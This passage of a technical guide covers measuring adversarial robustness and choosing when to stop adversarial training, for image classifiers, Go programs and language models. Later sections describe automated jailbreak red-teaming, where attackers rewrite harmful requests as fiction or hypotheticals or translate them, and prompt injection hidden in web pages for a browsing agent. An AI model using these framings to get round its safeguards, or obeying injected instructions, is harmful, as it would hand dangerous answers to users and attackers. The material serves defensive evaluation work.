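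In smoothing, the right noise level σ depends on the target radius. The two-class formula certifies a radius r only if the base classifier labels at least a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies correctly. For r = 0.5, that share is 97.7% with σ = 0.25. It falls to 84.1% with σ = 0.5, but the noisier copies are much harder to recognise. With σ = 0.1, even if the classifier labelled all 100,000 copies correctly, the certified radius would be only about 0.38, so no amount of training could reach a radius of 0.5. Larger images stay recognisable under more noise, so a σ chosen for CIFAR-10 is probably too small for ImageNet.

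No formula gives the best σ for noisy training copies. A team can try a few values, discard those that lower clean accuracy below the team's minimum, and compare the remaining models by their perturbation distances under a strong attack. Comparing them by accuracy on noisy images would favour the model trained on the most similar noise.

### Measuring distances on a randomized model

If the finished model uses no noise at prediction time, the validation attack should run without it too, and the earlier advice on distances applies unchanged. If the model does use noise, the measured distance can be too large or too small. It is too large when noisy gradients misdirect the attack, and training may then stop too soon. It is too small when the attack succeeds only because of a lucky draw. For example, if a harmless perturbation fools the model on 5% of draws, an attack that tries it at 100 steps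 will almost certainly record a success.

The following procedure deals with both:

1. Define success by a vote. A perturbation counts only if the model gets the image wrong on more than half of, say, 100 draws.
2. Average the gradient over ten draws at each step, then double the number until the measured distances stop falling.
3. Test each final perturbation again on new draws. If it no longer wins the vote, continue the search instead of recording the distance.
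4. Run the attack on the same network with the noise turned off, and test those perturbations on the noisy model. Add a gradient-free attack on a smaller set of images.
5. For each image, keep the smallest distance that passed the vote, whichever attack found it.

Like the other attack settings, the number of draws should stay the same at every checkpoint. When a distance is close to the stopping threshold, repeating the measurement with ten times as many draws is worth the extra computation, because it could show before deployment that the model is less robust than first measured.

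## Testing with attacks the model has not seen

The final robustness figure should come from attacks that played no part in training or stopping. An attack can be new to a model in several ways:

| What is new | Example for a model trained on PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Search method | Square, which uses no gradients, at 8/255 |
| Budget | PGD at 12/255 |
| Norm | An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 12 |
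| Kind of change | Warping or recolouring the image |
| Knowledge of the defence | An adaptive attack written for this model |

A new search method searches the same images that the training attack could reach, and it may find hardly any more adversarial examples on a soundly trained model. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity combined their new version of AutoPGD with the strongest existing version, and the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network fell only from 67.29% to 67.25%.

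A larger budget, another norm or another kind of change lets the attacker use images that earlier tests excluded, so the results of those tests are weak evidence of how the model will handle them. A model that withstands every change up to 12/255 also withstands every change up to 8/255, but a model that withstands every change up to 8/255 may fail at 12/255. On ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues found that changing the ℓ∞ budget moved all ten models in their ranking by at least two places. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from an ℓ∞ leaderboard in several norms and reports worst-case failures that testing in a single norm misses.

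An adaptive attack may succeed where standard attacks fail, even within the original norm and budget. Robustness to warping or recolouring is therefore no evidence that a model would withstand an adaptive attack.

### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack is the usual first test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it to work without tuning, because poorly tuned attacks had made many weak defences look strong. It runs four attacks:

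- APGD-CE is AutoPGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD-T is AutoPGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB-T is the minimum-norm attack FAB, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square makes random changes, keeps those that help, and sees only the model's scores. It may query the model 5,000 times per image.

AutoPGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed region. At set points in the run, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best point found so far.

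The loss in APGD-T is a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the model's raw class scores. In its simplest form, it is:

```
DLR = − ( correct class's score − highest other score )
        / ( highest score − third-highest score )
```

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 4, the loss is −2/6, or −0.33. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, so very large scores can't weaken this attack the way they can weaken one that uses cross-entropy.

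AutoAttack counts an image as fooled if any of the four attacks succeeds. These are some of Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10, with budgets of about 8/255:

| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training by Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
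| k-Winners-Take-All | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the PGD-trained network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same accuracy. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB-T left accuracy at 79.3%, the same as on clean inputs, while Square lowered it the most. Across 49 models without random components, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one, and by more than ten points for 13 of them.

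Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It is also a poor way to compare weak models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%. The paper also cites criticism that the attack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results are sensitive to image resolution.

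### Leaderboards and adaptive attacks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack and ranks them by the resulting robust accuracy, or by a lower figure if someone has found a stronger attack. In April 2026, the newest entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were from 2024. The leading model had 73.71% robust accuracy and had trained on 300 million generated images.

Progress on this leaderboard has come at a cost in clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were 7.6 points less accurate on clean images, on average. Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, one using MeanSparse, because it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse is an add-on that removes small variations from a trained network's internal features. An adapted attack, which replaces the add-on's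 unhelpful gradients with an approximation, changes the result. The last row comes from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100:

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

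All three networks appear more robust with MeanSparse when tested with AutoAttack, but the adapted attack shows that each is slightly less robust with it than without it. A team that used AutoAttack to choose between checkpoints with and without MeanSparse would have kept the less robust version of each network.

A standard attack can also target the wrong class. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that add dummy classes to catch attacked images. Standard attacks push an image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. In these models that is a dummy class, which the defence treats as harmless, so AutoAttack severely overestimates the models' robustness.

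Even a defence designed with adaptive attackers in mind can fail against a simple one. The AAA-sine defence changes a model's output scores to mislead attackers who can see only those scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes an attack that lowers its objective until progress stalls, then switches to raising it. This attack reduced accuracy under AAA-sine from 61.7% to 41.5%. On its software page, RobustBench offers to add any adaptive attack that complements the standard ones.

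### Changes that no norm describes

Attackers aren't limited to small changes in pixel values. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) assembled ImageNet-UA, a suite that includes four new attacks, to test models on changes they weren't trained on. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to such attacks.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, used eight attacks from a later version of the suite and four others. One of the four, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, and another, ReColor, changes an image's colours. The table shows part of their results for two CIFAR-10 networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks. The second also had a penalty on how much random noise changes its scores:

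| Attack | ℓ∞ training | With noise penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 51.0% | 40.6% |
| ℓ2 | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| StAdv | 6.3% | 42.3% |
| ReColor | 56.3% | 70.0% |
| Artificial snow | 36.8% | 33.4% |
| Coarser pixels | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| Average over all 12 attacks | 48.7% | 51.6% |
| Correct under all 12 attacks | 1.3% | 8.4% |

The first network's ℓ∞ accuracy of 51.0% gives no hint that StAdv would fool it on almost every image.

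Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, made larger changes with StyleGAN, an image generator. Its "style" settings control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and its "noise" settings control fine detail. The attack adjusts these settings until the classifier makes a mistake. They trained scene classifiers on different attacks and tested each on several others:

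| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Warping | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Warping | 76.3% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| StyleGAN settings | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |

Training on StyleGAN changes transferred best, though it was weaker than direct training against PGD, warping and recolouring.

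With changes this large, testers need to check that the original label is still correct. Poursaeed and colleagues showed 4,800 altered images to three people each, and the majority agreed with the intended label for 99.2% of them. They also attacked a classifier protected by randomized smoothing, and its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 21.7% on images with altered style. Randomized smoothing certifies predictions only against small ℓ2 changes, so this result doesn't contradict the certificate.

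### When the correct label changes

A model can also be wrong because its answer stays the same. If someone edits a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8 and the model still answers "3", the image is an invariance-based adversarial example. Let C(x̃) be the model's label for the altered image, O(x̃) the label people would give it, and y the original label:

```
ordinary adversarial example:           C(x̃) ≠ y   and   O(x̃) = y
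invariance-based adversarial example:   C(x̃) = y   and   O(x̃) ≠ y
```

Rauter and colleagues tested what adversarial training does to this second kind of error on MNIST. They used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and 100 invariance-based examples that people had drawn with a pixel editor:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
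| Adversarial, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on the invariance-based examples by 22 points. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the test used only 100 images, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A plausible cause is that adversarial training teaches the model to keep the same answer under every change within the budget, including changes that turn one digit into another.

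Training on both kinds of example at once gave the best balance. People had to label the invariance-based training images, because the algorithm that made them often assigned the wrong digit. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary model with the algorithm's labels, its clean accuracy fell to 7.9%.

These results suggest that the distance target should stay below the smallest change that alters the correct label. If a change of 0.25 turns a particular 3 into an 8, a model that still classifies it as a 3 at changes up to 0.3 gets a better distance score by misclassifying the image.

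### Random failures instead of the worst case

Some systems face random disturbances more often than deliberate attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model's answer stays correct under a random perturbation:

```
PR(x) = probability that the model labels x + δ correctly,  with δ drawn at random
```

Their benchmark covers 229 models on seven data sets. These figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value:

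| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PR, noise 0.03 | PR, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

The noise-trained network withstands 99.1% of random changes at a budget where AutoAttack fools it on every image.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and that separate methods for it may have little practical value. But their robustness scores cover only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying a score by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all images that the model classifies correctly with noise. At a noise level of 0.03, this share is about 93% for the noise-trained network and 84% for the PGD-trained one. At 0.12, the PGD-trained network does better, with about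 80% compared with 66%. If a system will face only mild random noise, adversarial training may therefore do more harm than good.

### Counting the worst attack on each input

Like union accuracy and AutoAttack, the final test should count an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack. In this invented example, three attacks run on the same ten images:

| Attack | Images fooled | Robust accuracy |
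|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 70% |
| C | 1, 6, 7 | 70% |
| Worst attack on each image | 1 to 7 | 30% |

The model's average accuracy across the three attacks is 67%, and its lowest accuracy against any single attack is 60%, but it classifies only three images correctly under all three.

The team can't calculate the last row from the accuracy under each attack alone. It would have been 0% if no two attacks had fooled the same image, and 60% if B and C had fooled only images that A also fools. The team therefore has to record the result for every image under every attack.

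### A test protocol

1. Before training, write down which attacks will train the model, choose the checkpoint and test the result. Fix their budgets, steps and restarts.
2. Set aside one family of attacks, such as warping, and don't run it on any version of the model until the end. Check that its code works on an unrelated network.
3. Train the model, choose the checkpoint with the validation attacks alone, and freeze the weights.
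4. Run AutoAttack and then an adaptive attack within the threat model. Its author should know how the defence works and look for parts that give standard attacks a misleading gradient or the wrong goal.
5. Run the reserved family once.
6. Report clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack, and accuracy under the worst attack on each image. Give the last figure once for attacks within the threat model and once for all attacks.

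Whoever writes the adaptive attack may revise it as often as necessary, because the model no longer changes and each revision can only bring the measured accuracy closer to the true figure. If the reserved attack family lies outside the threat model, a poor result doesn't refute the original claim, but users should know about it.

### Why a test attack loses its value once it affects the model

Suppose a team tests its final checkpoint with StAdv, gets a poor result and chooses a different model. Because the StAdv result influenced that choice, the new model's StAdv score no longer measures how well it handles unfamiliar attacks.

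Dai and colleagues' two networks show how misleading that score could be. A team choosing between them by StAdv accuracy would take the one with the noise penalty and could report a gain of 36 points. But both networks average 52.5% accuracy on the other 11 attacks. Testing on new images wouldn't reveal this if StAdv were still the only attack used.

The same applies to changing the number of epochs or the learning rate after seeing a test result. A team that makes any such change should reclassify the attack as a validation attack and find a new one for the final test. Good test attacks are scarce, so a team should use them rarely.

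AutoAttack has been public since 2020, and designers can run it as often as they like while developing a defence. It may therefore have served as a validation attack for many published models, which is another reason to add an adaptive attack.

### Retraining when a new attack appears

After a model is in use, someone may discover an attack that defeats it. Training again from the beginning takes a long time, so the quicker option is to fine-tune the existing model on the new attack. Dai and colleagues call this continual robust training. They started with a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 attacks and fine-tuned it for ten epochs on each new attack in turn:

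| Latest training attack | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| ReColor | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |

Fine-tuning on StAdv lowered the network's ℓ2 accuracy by 24 points. Training on ℓ∞ restored the lost accuracy, probably because the two norms are closely related, but erased most of the robustness to StAdv. At the end, the network correctly classified only 2.5% of images under all four attacks.

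To reduce this forgetting, Dai and colleagues penalize the distance between the model's scores on the clean image and on the attacked one. They base this on a bound for the difference in loss between two attacks:

```
loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2  ≤  M · mean( s₁(x) + s₂(x) ) + D
```

Here sᵢ(x) is the furthest that attack i can move the scores for image x, M limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D allows for the finite sample of images. The penalty directly reduces only the term for the attack in use. It helps against another attack only if that attack also comes to move the scores less, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

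The penalty often helped in practice. It raised the share of images on which the network withstood all four attacks from 2.5% to 19.2%. Continuing to train on the old attacks helped more. When each batch used one known attack, and attacks the model did badly against were chosen more often, the share was 29.4%. Adding the penalty raised it to 34.9%.

Training from scratch on the strongest of the four attacks for each image reached 37.4% but took 61 hours. The best of the faster updates took about 3.4 hours for the last attack, but the whole sequence, including the initial training, took 27 hours. Training from scratch with a randomly chosen attack per batch took 13 hours and reached 30.8%. Fine-tuning therefore saves time mainly when the robust model already exists. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results.

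An update needs its own stopping rule. Dai and colleagues' definition of success allows a higher loss during a grace period after a new attack appears, then requires the worst-case loss over all known attacks to fall below a stricter limit. A team can apply this by choosing the update's checkpoint on held-out images under every known attack. To a team that checked only StAdv, the first update above would seem successful, because accuracy rose from 2.1% to 54.5%. After the update, StAdv is a training attack, so the next test needs an attack the model has not trained on.

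## Stopping rules for language models and game-playing systems

Developers also put language models and game-playing programs through rounds of attack and retraining, but there is no natural way to measure the size of these attacks. An attacker can rewrite a whole request or play any legal sequence of moves. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to a model's robustness. RAD's rule of stopping when the attack finds nothing new doesn't work for text either, because an attacker can word the same trick in endless ways.

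Developers therefore track other quantities:

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | The share of harmful requests that the model answers, or of games that it loses | A useless answer counts as much as a dangerous one |
| Severity of harm | How specific and convincing the harmful answers are | A low average can hide a few dangerous answers |
| Attacker effort | The tries or computation that a successful attack needs | A better attack may need far less |
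| Variety of attacks | How much the attacks differ from each other | New wording can hide an old trick |

A success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained language models to attack another language model. Before training, the attackers succeeded on at most 4% of harmful requests with one try, but on 15% to 23% with eight. By the end of training, they succeeded on every request within eight tries, so the eight-try rate could no longer show any change.

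### Attacker effort in place of distance

The closest counterpart to the minimal perturbation is a measure of robustness from research on Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines a program's robustness as the least computation needed to train an opponent that beats it in a given share of games. The opponent may not use more computation per move than the program does.

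Nobody can try every way of training an opponent, so the measured effort is an upper bound on the effort actually needed, just as a measured distance is an upper bound on the true distance. A rule that stops training once attacks take enough effort can therefore stop too early. The definition also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who can copy the program's weights wins half the games without any training, so Tseng and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the network but not copy it.

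### Nine rounds of Go

They tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. It plays better than any human, but an earlier attack had beaten it in 97% of games by getting it to form a ring of stones that it failed to protect. Amateurs easily learn to defend against this trick.

In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new version of the attacker then trained against the improved defender. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search, measured in "visits", affects how hard it is to beat. The attacker started against a defender that searched little, and the amount of search usually increased once the attacker won 75% of its training games, so the last column of the table gives a rough idea of the attacker's progress. One GPU-day is one V100 GPU running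 for a day.

| Round | Defender training, GPU-days | Attacker training, GPU-days | Most visits the attacker trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

With 256 visits, each defender soon won over 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, and it could usually beat all the earlier attackers too. Training the nine attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the nine defenders.

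Tseng and colleagues stopped training each defender when its win rate levelled off. For the attackers, they "did not have a consistent stopping criterion", but usually aimed for a high win rate at some number of visits or limited the run to a rough number of steps. They ended the whole loop when they ran out of compute.

Several of the rules for ending rounds would have stopped this loop too early. In round 1, the attacker needed 238 GPU-days to reach 1,024 visits. In round 5, the attacker used 862 GPU-days and reached only 32. This looks like a large gain in robustness, but the attacker from round 9 could beat every earlier defender, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 had got stuck refining a mediocre strategy.

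The round-9 attacker won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers that were not part of the earlier rounds. The first won 81% of games at 512 visits after using about 5% as much computation as the defender, and the second won 91% after using 9%. The defender was still strong at this setting, since KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits. But the new attackers won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits.

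The new attackers needed little compute to beat the defender at 512 visits, but they did not find the weakness at 4,096 visits that the round-9 attacker exploited. A team should therefore test with both kinds of attacker before it stops training.

A plateau is hard to interpret for both attackers and defenders. The original attack on KataGo made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a winning strategy. In round 9, the defender's win rate with 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%, but its win rate with 300 visits stayed at about 97%, so anyone tracking only the 300-visit rate would have seen no reason to continue.

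KataGo's developer added positions from two new attacks to the training data, and the attacks' win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to adapt an older attacker, which beat the updated program in 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

### When success rises and harm falls

Unlike losses in Go, a language model's harmful answers can vary in severity, from useless to dangerous, so Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, measured both how often an attack got an answer and how harmful the answer was. They trained one language model, the attacker, to rewrite harmful requests so that a second, the defender, would answer them. They then trained the defender to refuse the rewrites that had worked. In rounds 2 and 3, they trained the attacker further against the defender from the previous round.

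The harm score gives zero for a refusal. For any other answer, a language model rates its convincingness c and its specificity s from 1 to 5:

```
harm score = (c + s − 2) / 8
```

An answer rated 5 on both scores 1, while one rated 2 and 1 scores 0.125. The first column of results below is the average over five attack methods that played no part in training. The other columns describe the attacker from the loop:

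| Round | Harm score, held-out attacks | Raw success, loop's attacker | Convincingness | Harm score, loop's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.51 | 4.79 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.62 | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.76 | 2.38 | 0.22 |

Raw success rose while the harm score fell because the harm score multiplies the share of requests answered by the average quality of the answers. On BeaverTails, one of the two sets of harmful requests, the attacker got an answer to 52% of requests in round 1, with an average quality of 0.94, for a harm score of 0.49. In round 3 it got an answer to 82%, but the average quality was only 0.16, so the harm score was 0.13.

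A team that tracks raw success would conclude that the defender is getting worse and that training has to continue or change, while a team that tracks the harm score on held-out attacks would see continued but shrinking gains and might soon stop. The harm score is the better basis for the decision if vague answers are harmless. But the rise in raw success shows that the model refuses less often under this attack, so the team should read a sample of the answers before stopping.

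Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains (0.207, 0.110 and 0.047) as a sign of convergence, but three rounds are too few to establish that. Gains have to shrink as a score approaches zero, and the third round still removed 29% of the harm remaining after the second. The Go attackers also seemed to be running out of new attacks in round 5, but a much stronger one appeared four rounds later.

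The harm score also varied between attacks, which the average does not show. After round 3, it was still about 0.25 under PAIR, which rewrites a request in response to each refusal. On JailbreakBench, the other set of requests, the score for requests translated into less common languages had risen from 0.040 before training to 0.104.

A separate experiment shows why the held-out attacks matter. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained another defender in the same way, but only on attacks from PAIR. On BeaverTails, its harm score under PAIR was 0.080, compared with 0.451 for the round-1 defender from the main experiment, so a team that validated with PAIR alone would have kept it. But it was worse on average across all five attacks, with a harm score of 0.342, compared with 0.272 for the round-1 defender.

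### When the attacker runs out of variety

An attacker that learns from its successes may keep repeating whatever works. To measure this, Tava, a researcher at Microsoft, converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The variety score is the average distance between attacks on the same harmful request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. Each round consisted of two updates to the attacker and one to the defender, and the experiment had three separate runs:

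| Round | Variety kept, runs 1 to 3 | Success with one try, runs 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 108%, 84%, 79% | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| 8 | 67%, 77%, 79% | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| 12 | 63%, 61%, 63% | 85%, 58%, 77% |

By round 12, the attacks had become 37% to 39% less varied. Part of this drop came from longer attacks, which tend to resemble each other more. Among attacks of similar length, the drop was 28% to 32%. The attackers also increasingly presented the request as fiction or as a hypothetical question. This approach accounted for 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

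The success rates in the table come from tests on the original model, which was never retrained to resist the attacks. The attacker's success rate also rose against the defender being retrained, from a median of 4% in the attacker's first three updates to 40% in its last three. A defender that learned faster could lower this rate without becoming much safer. Suppose that four approaches each fool a model 40% of the time, and the attacker has come to use only one. If retraining reduces that approach's success rate to 5%, the measured rate is also 5%, but an attacker that used all four equally would still succeed 31% of the time.

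A falling success rate may therefore mean that the attacker has become narrower, not that the model has become safer. Testing the attacker on the original model, which doesn't change, helps to distinguish a weaker attacker from a stronger defender. Under one of Tava's preset rules, a run counted as a failure if the attacker's success rate against the original model within eight tries had once reached 50% and then stayed at or below 10% for four checkpoints. This rule would not catch an attacker that still fools the original model with a single trick, so a team also needs to measure how varied the attacks are.

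The success rates are imprecise because they come from only 26 harmful requests. A rate of 58%, for example, has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Tava also decided to end the runs after seeing earlier results, partly because of the budget, and warns that this can make the statistics look more certain than they are.

### Training attacker and defender together

Some teams alternate between updating the attacker and the defender within a single training run. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) switched between the two every ten training steps. The defender earned rewards for safe responses to attacks and for helpful answers to harmless requests. Both rewards fluctuated as the models adapted to each other, then settled after about 500 steps. The team trained until then while checking that helpfulness stayed high.

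Settled rewards show that the two models have stopped gaining on each other, but this can happen with a weak attacker. When both models started without special training, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on its own first. They also compared attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. In the table, AdvGame is the method from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which also trains separate attacker and defender models:

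| Training | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AdvGame, 7B attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

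The larger attacker produced a safer defender, although rewards settled in both runs. Still, 24% of attacks from a collection of older role-playing prompts succeeded against the safer defender. The attacker had settled on a few ways of framing requests, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest may be the reason. Two methods for keeping the attacker's word choices more random did not solve the problem. The researchers propose rewarding new strategies or adding attacks from outside sources.

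Testing saved attackers and defenders from all stages of training against each other shows more than testing only the latest pair. *MAGIC* (2026) reports such a test and concludes that its attacker and defender reached an equilibrium, because the attacker became harder and harder to improve. A loss of variety could also have made the attacker harder to improve.

Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, used this kind of test to choose a checkpoint. Their defender is a guardrail, a language model that approves or blocks another model's actions. Average attack success across all saved attackers fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first defender update and 32.7% after the second. The next two updates brought no improvement, so they kept the version from the second update. They ran the comparison on their 65 training scenarios, so it doesn't show how that version handles new ones. Different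 attackers were strongest against different defenders, which is a good reason to keep the old attackers.

### Over-refusal as the cost of safety

A language model could defeat every attack by refusing every request. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is therefore the counterpart of lost clean accuracy in image classifiers. Measured over-refusal depends strongly on which harmless requests are used. After round 1, the defender in Markasserithodi et al. refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 harmless XSTest requests that resemble harmful ones.

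Most of these refusals involved fiction. The defender answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures, but 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters and 8% of safe requests set in games or stories. Its attacker had relied heavily on fiction, so the defender had learned to refuse most requests that involved it. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a general test of answer quality, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

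A stopping rule needs both a harm score and an over-refusal figure after every round, but Markasserithodi and colleagues report over-refusal only for round 1. The harm score more than halved over the next two rounds, and without over-refusal figures for those rounds, readers can't tell how much of that gain came from refusing more harmless requests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' results show that the choice can depend on the limit. Using the 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of the 7-billion-parameter one reduced attack success on WildJailbreak by 10.5 points, but the share of harmless requests the defender answered there also fell by 6.8 points. A team that requires the defender to answer at least 90% of harmless requests would have to keep the less safe model.

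The equivalent drawback in Go is weaker ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the defender from round 9.

### Loops with no planned end

A developer may also continue the loop for as long as the product is in use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this approach for an AI agent that operates a web browser. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will follow them. OpenAI trained a language model to find such attacks and let it test each idea in a simulator before choosing one. This model could also read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot do.

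OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent, giving priority to attacks that still worked, and had released one to all users by the time of the post. The company also uses the attacks to improve safeguards outside the model. It considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive. The post doesn't report how much an attack costs before or after retraining, so readers can't judge progress toward that aim.

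Even if a training loop has no planned end, the developer needs a rule for deciding when a new version is good enough to release in place of the current one.

### A combined rule

Before training starts, the team fixes the harmful requests, the number of tries and the compute for each attack. It also chooses harmless requests that include borderline ones like those in XSTest. It sets aside some attack families for validation and another for the final test. After each round, it measures four things:

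- **Harm (H).** For each harmful request, take the highest harm score that any attack achieved, then average over the requests. The attacks should come from the loop's current and earlier attackers, at least two fresh ones and the validation families. The fresh attackers should start from different points, since the Go attackers' results depended heavily on where they began.
- **Variety (V).** Compare the variety of the loop's attacks with that of the untrained attacker. Tava's threshold of 75% is a reasonable convention.
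- **Attacker strength (A).** Measure the loop's attacker on the original model. If its success there drops, the attacker has become weaker.
- **Refusals (F).** Measure the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

```
best ← none,  reference ← 1,  waited ← 0
while the compute limit allows another full round:
    train the attacker, then retrain the model
    train fresh attackers against the new model
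    measure H, V, A and F
    if F ≤ refusal limit and H ≤ reference − margin:
        best ← this model,  reference ← H,  waited ← 0
    otherwise:
        waited ← waited + 1
    if V < 75% or A has dropped:
        broaden or restart the attacker,  waited ← 0
    otherwise if F ≤ refusal limit and H ≤ target:  stop
    otherwise if waited = patience:  stop
return best and the reason for stopping
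```

The compute limit has to include the fresh attackers, which may take far more compute than retraining the model. Because the harm score is an average, the team should also read the worst answers and reject any model that gives a truly dangerous one.

In this invented example, the target for H is 0.10, the margin is 0.02, patience is 2 and the refusal limit is 8%. The attacker's success on the original model never drops:

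| Round | Harm, loop's attacker alone | Harm, all attacks (H) | Variety | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 95% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 85% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 60% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% | 6% |
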